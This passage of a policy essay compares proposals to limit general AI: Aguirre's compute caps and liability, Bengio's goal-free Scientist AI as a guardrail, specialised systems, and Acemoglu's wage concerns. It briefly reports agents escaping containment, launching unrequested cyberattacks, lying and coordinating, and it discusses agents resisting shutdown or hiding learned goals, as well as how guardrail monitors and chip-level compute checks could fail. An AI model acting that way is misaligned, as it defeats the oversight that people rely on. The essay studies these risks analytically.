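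The law could still influence developers a little. An employer can't use a score that nobody can corroborate, so a system that shows its evidence should be worth more than one that gives only a number. But employers can still replace people with AI, as long as a person makes the decision. The owner of the law practice wouldn't even have to give notice, because she chose not to hire another junior and dismissed nobody.

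## Proposals to stop short of general AI

Taxes and employment laws can change how firms use AI, but they leave developers free to build machines that could do anyone's job. Some researchers want developers to build powerful tools or specialised systems instead of a general machine that acts on its own, and some of them also want governments to restrict or ban such machines. Their reasons differ, which matters because a limit designed to keep AI under control may do little for wages.

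### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) breaks AGI down into three properties. A system has strong *autonomy* if it can carry out complicated tasks with little human oversight, strong *generality* if it can do many things nobody specifically trained it for, and strong *intelligence* if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. He thinks people are so effective because they combine all three, and that machines with the same combination could replace them wholesale.

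Aguirre would let developers build narrow systems as tools, including autonomous ones such as self-driving cars and expert ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. His use of "tool" is broader than Karnofsky's, since a self-driving car acts by itself. He proposes stricter rules as a system gains more of the three properties. A *safety case* is a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

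| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | A safety case, if the risk calls for one |
| Strong in two | Registration with the government | A safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on the risk of major harm, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
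| Above the computing caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The fourth row allows AGI, but only with guarantees that nobody can yet give. Developers may also have already built systems that fall under it. Autonomy lagged behind the other two properties when he wrote the essay in March 2025, but some agents now write software for hours without help, using general models that match experts at many tasks. Applying the rules today would probably restrict products already on sale.

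### Computing caps and liability

Aguirre would cap the total computing behind any AI output at 10^27 *FLOP*, or elementary calculations, which was more than anyone had used to train a model when he wrote. He would also cap the speed at which a system runs at 10^20 FLOP a second. Developers would have to report their computing starting at 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP a second. The total includes the computing behind a model's training data, so a developer couldn't evade the cap by training a small model on a larger one's answers.

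These caps are mainly a barrier to superintelligence. Restrepo cites estimates of brain capacity under which 10^20 operations a second is equivalent to 100 to 10,000 human brains. Aguirre accepts that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent an AGI that could disrupt society.

He therefore relies on liability for systems below the caps. The developer of a system strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if the developer had been careful. A court could make any one of the companies involved pay the full amount, and executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence. A developer would face only ordinary liability if it showed that its system was small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

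Suppose a product would earn $2 billion but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so a developer that had to pay for it would not release the product. But a company worth only $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $1 billion and releasing the product is still profitable. Aguirre recognises that liability is the wrong way to prevent very large harms, and wants it mainly as a quick measure while governments set up a regulator.

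In August 2026 Aguirre applied the argument to Zuckerberg's second letter. According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Zuckerberg manifesto sketches out Meta’s ambitions for world-changing AI technology* (2026), he said that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment" and asked how anyone could control something so much more capable than people. He wanted governments to pause advanced AI development. Yet his plan offers people more security as decision-makers than as workers. His own essay expects "huge labor displacement" over a period of years even if nobody builds AGI, and says societies will probably need some form of universal basic income or assets.

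### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio would keep AI general and intelligent but remove its autonomy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Asked whether a new drug will lower blood pressure, the system might give a probability of 70 per cent and explain the evidence, but it would have no preference about whether the drug works.

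They worry about agents because an agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it avoids being switched off and gains more power. An agent can also behave well in training while learning a different goal from the one its developers intended. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio pointed to recent incidents in which agents escaped containment and launched cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

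A system that only predicts can still influence events. If it forecasts that a candidate will lose an election, her supporters may stay at home and make the forecast come true. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system to predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. It would then have no incentive to choose a self-fulfilling forecast.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" proposes using the Scientist AI as a research tool for human scientists, a guardrail for AI agents, and a way to build superintelligence more safely. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and block the action if that chance was above a set limit. The limit would have to be very low for an agent that takes many actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, each with an independent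 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, it has a 63 per cent chance of causing harm at least once that day.

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the system. LawZero's main result so far is a mathematical safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also from LawZero, explains that developers would train the predictor to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it could learn from what people write without adopting their aims. They would never reward it for the effects of its answers. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to give many misleading answers in a coordinated way, but the training penalises inaccurate probabilities and does nothing to encourage coordination.

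If the safety case's assumptions hold, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. LawZero has proposed experiments to test those assumptions. The safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the C$300 million will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada. Nvidia has also donated computing for training and testing the core parts of LawZero's system, according to LawZero (2026).

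### The technical case for specialists

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) rejects AGI on the grounds that generality is a poor engineering goal. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics of today's language models, is a co-author. The paper argues that even people aren't general, and seem so only because we judge them by tasks that people can do. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but programs that play far better are no longer difficult to write.

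They argue for specialised systems, with one AI to fold proteins and another to fold laundry. Resources are limited, so a system that spreads its computing over many tasks has less for each, and training on one task can make it worse at another. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem.

The theorem is weaker support than it looks, because it covers every possible problem, including ones with no pattern to learn. Law and accountancy both require a system to read documents, follow rules and do arithmetic, so training on one may help with the other. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also objects that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited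 amounts of these. That is true, but it also means that a machine could be far more general than a person without being general in their strict sense.

"Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", the proposed alternative to general AI, would not halt AI development. Such a system could learn to exceed people at any task they can do and at useful tasks they can't, and its proponents would measure progress by how quickly it learns. If it needed a week to learn a new occupation, people would have that occupation to themselves for about a week. In the past, new tasks have protected wages because machines took much longer to catch up. This kind of specialisation would protect workers no more than Microsoft's plan for superintelligence in separate domains.

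### Acemoglu's objection to AGI

Acemoglu is mainly concerned about wages and what happens to democracy without them. He criticised the race to AGI in an August 2026 essay for *Nature*. According to Ekonomim's *Daron Acemoğlu, Nature'a yazdı*, he argued that AGI would expose both highly skilled and routine occupations to automation, and that no earlier technology had displaced labour on such a scale. He cited industrial robots as a warning, because they raised productivity while employment and wages fell in some of the regions most exposed to them. He wrote that societies can't remain stable if they exclude large numbers of people from economic opportunity.

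The essay calls for changes to taxation, independent AI institutions and a legal framework for data markets. These measures would steer investment, whereas Aguirre's caps would forbid some systems. Acemoglu objects to AGI partly because it competes with better projects for attention. At a panel reported by MIT Sloan, he called the ambition "the enemy of pro-worker AI". His own research group is building prototypes of a tool that identifies what pupils haven't understood and suggests how a teacher could group them. A medium-sized language model is enough for this, according to Inc. Russia, so a computing cap probably wouldn't block it.

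Noah Smith is most doubtful about steering general technologies. In *Why I didn't sign the "We Must Act Now" statement (yet)*, on Noahpinion, he argues that the more general a technology is, the less its inventors know about how businesses will use it. His argument also gives governments a reason to prefer narrower tools, because their effects are easier to foresee.

| Proposal | Main reason | What developers would avoid | Protection for paid work |
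|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Loss of control | Strength in all three properties without guarantees, and anything above the caps | Slower displacement |
| Bengio and colleagues | Loss of control | AI with goals of its own | None directly |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Better performance | One system for everything, though they would not ban it | None |
| Acemoglu | Wages and democracy | Tools that mainly replace workers, through incentives rather than a ban | The main purpose |

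### Narrow products from a general model

Under Aguirre's liability rules, a system counts as narrow only if its developer specifically designed and trained it for a limited set of tasks. A general model sold as 100 products, each instructed to discuss one subject such as tax or leases, would not qualify. A passive system must also remain passive under "modest modification". These definitions are sensible because they apply to the underlying model, whatever the developer calls it.

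Regulators would still have to decide what counts as a modest modification. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous, and that improving one of the three properties tends to improve the others. He suggests training systems to be bad at long-term planning or to avoid questions about what to do. Either restriction would make them less useful to customers, who often want advice on what to do.

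Even if the rules worked as intended, they would not protect jobs, because a set of narrow models could still replace most of a company's office staff.

### Adding a loop

Almost anyone who can program could turn an accurate predictor into an agent. Suppose a driver wants to contest a parking fine. A short program has a language model write 50 letters, uses the predictor to estimate each letter's chance of success, and sends the one with the highest estimate. When the council replies, the program adds the reply to the predictor's input and starts again. The program as a whole is pursuing the goal of overturning the fine, even though the predictor still has no goal.

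LawZero plans to have separate code handle actions such as searching and using tools, with a guardrail that withholds answers whose estimated risk is too high. People could read and change the goal written in that code, which is an advantage over an agent whose aims are hidden in billions of numerical weights. LawZero is now researching agentic systems built on the predictor, but the published safety case doesn't cover them.

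A Scientist AI could make human direction more reliable even if people used it to build agents. But it wouldn't preserve human participation, since such an agent could contest a driver's fine without involving the driver or a lawyer. A predictor that never acts can also replace workers. If it can estimate which of 50 leases would best protect a client, an employer has less need for the junior employee who used to compare them.

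### Checking a limit and dealing with refusal

Aguirre proposes building checks on computing into the chips themselves. ASML alone makes the machines needed to produce advanced AI chips, and TSMC manufactures most of the chips, so a few companies could apply the rules to almost the entire supply. Each chip could require regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. The governor could also estimate a chip's location from how quickly it replies, because no signal travels faster than light.

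Such a system can count calculations without seeing the data, which protects commercial secrets. But a count can't show whether the calculations trained a protein model or an autonomous hacker. The system would also miss small models on ordinary computers, such as Muse Glimmer, which Meta released openly in August 2026. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on the open release of powerful models, partly because users can remove their safeguards.

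The caps would also become less effective as algorithms improved. He cites a study which found that the computing needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate held for the most capable models, after five years a developer would need only about 10^25 calculations to do what had previously taken 10^27. The cap would have to fall a hundredfold, to the level at which reporting now begins, to prevent the same capability.

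A developer that refused to comply would face legal action in its own country, but a country that refused would be harder to deal with. Aguirre's plan begins with a US pause, which the US could lift if others didn't follow. The US, China and other chip-making countries would then negotiate an agreement, enforced by an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Countries that stayed out would have trouble buying advanced chips.

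Whether governments would keep such an agreement depends largely on how dangerous they think AGI is. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 5 to a country, while being the only one to break it is worth 10 if the country keeps control of its AGI and −100 if it doesn't. Breaking the agreement is then the better choice only if the country puts the chance of losing control below about 4.5 per cent. This example shows why Aguirre says the US and China must each decide for their own reasons not to build superintelligence. But if a country expects its rival to build AGI anyway, keeping the agreement no longer avoids the danger.

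Refusal would also be a problem for Bengio's guardrail. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he says it must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. The guardrail could stay within a cap that everyone obeyed, but if one developer secretly exceeded the cap, the others might be unable to build a guardrail good enough to contain that developer's agents, because Aguirre's cap makes no exception for passive systems.

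### What stopping would cost

The strongest argument against stopping is that people might have to do without some advances in medicine and science. Aguirre admits that cures would take longer and that this matters, but he thinks the loss might be surprisingly small. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that GPT-4 did, so at least some important science needs far less than his caps allow. But biologists had already defined the problem AlphaFold worked on, and a general system might be more useful where nobody knows which problem to solve.

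Aguirre adds that if AGI has benefits tools can't provide, humanity can wait until AGI is safe and almost everyone will still enjoy them, but people who die in the meantime will not. If AGI would have produced a treatment five years earlier for a disease that kills a million people a year, up to five million people would die because of the delay. Aguirre could reasonably accept those deaths if the alternative carried a substantial risk of human extinction. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the size of that risk, which nobody can measure well.

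Stopping could also mean giving up a lot of economic growth. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that huge productivity gains from automation would need something close to AGI. He doubts such gains are coming soon, so he doesn't think society would lose much by changing course. Someone who expects AGI within a few years would expect a much larger loss.

The Jamaica Gleaner reports a different objection from Zuckerberg, who warns that everyone else will be worse off if a few companies, institutions or governments control advanced AI. He wants the US to build energy and infrastructure faster to stay ahead of rivals including China. Computing caps could concentrate power further, because whoever issued permission to run the chips would have great power over everyone who used them. Aguirre concedes that within one country his scheme looks a lot like nationalising computing.

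He replies that AGI would concentrate power much more, in its owners or in the machines themselves. He would also spread the benefits of tools through public and nonprofit developers, payments for people's data, and assistants with a legal duty to their users. These measures seem compatible with the caps but would need separate laws, so a government could adopt the controls without sharing the benefits.

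### Stopping and slowing

Proposals differ in what they would stop. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The statement would still allow a machine only slightly better than people at most paid work. Aguirre's own plan is stricter about AGI, but it too leaves open the possibility of building more powerful systems later.

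Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed milder measures: putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. The ceiling OpenAI proposed in November is also closer to slowing than stopping, since it would rise as safety techniques improved.

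Bengio went further in October with an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). By late November he wanted companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He is still building the Scientist AI, so he presumably objects to more capable agents and not to every improvement in prediction.

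Slowing AI development could help workers even if AI eventually reached the same capabilities, because wages can collapse just from automation moving too fast for investment and retraining to keep up. Suppose a machine that can do a junior lawyer's whole job is four doublings of METR's time horizon away. With one doubling every four months, it would arrive in 16 months; with one every eight months, it would arrive in 32. The junior lawyer would have more time to gain experience or change profession, but the machine would still arrive. A ban on superintelligence alone wouldn't prevent this, because a machine doesn't need to be superintelligent to do a junior lawyer's job.
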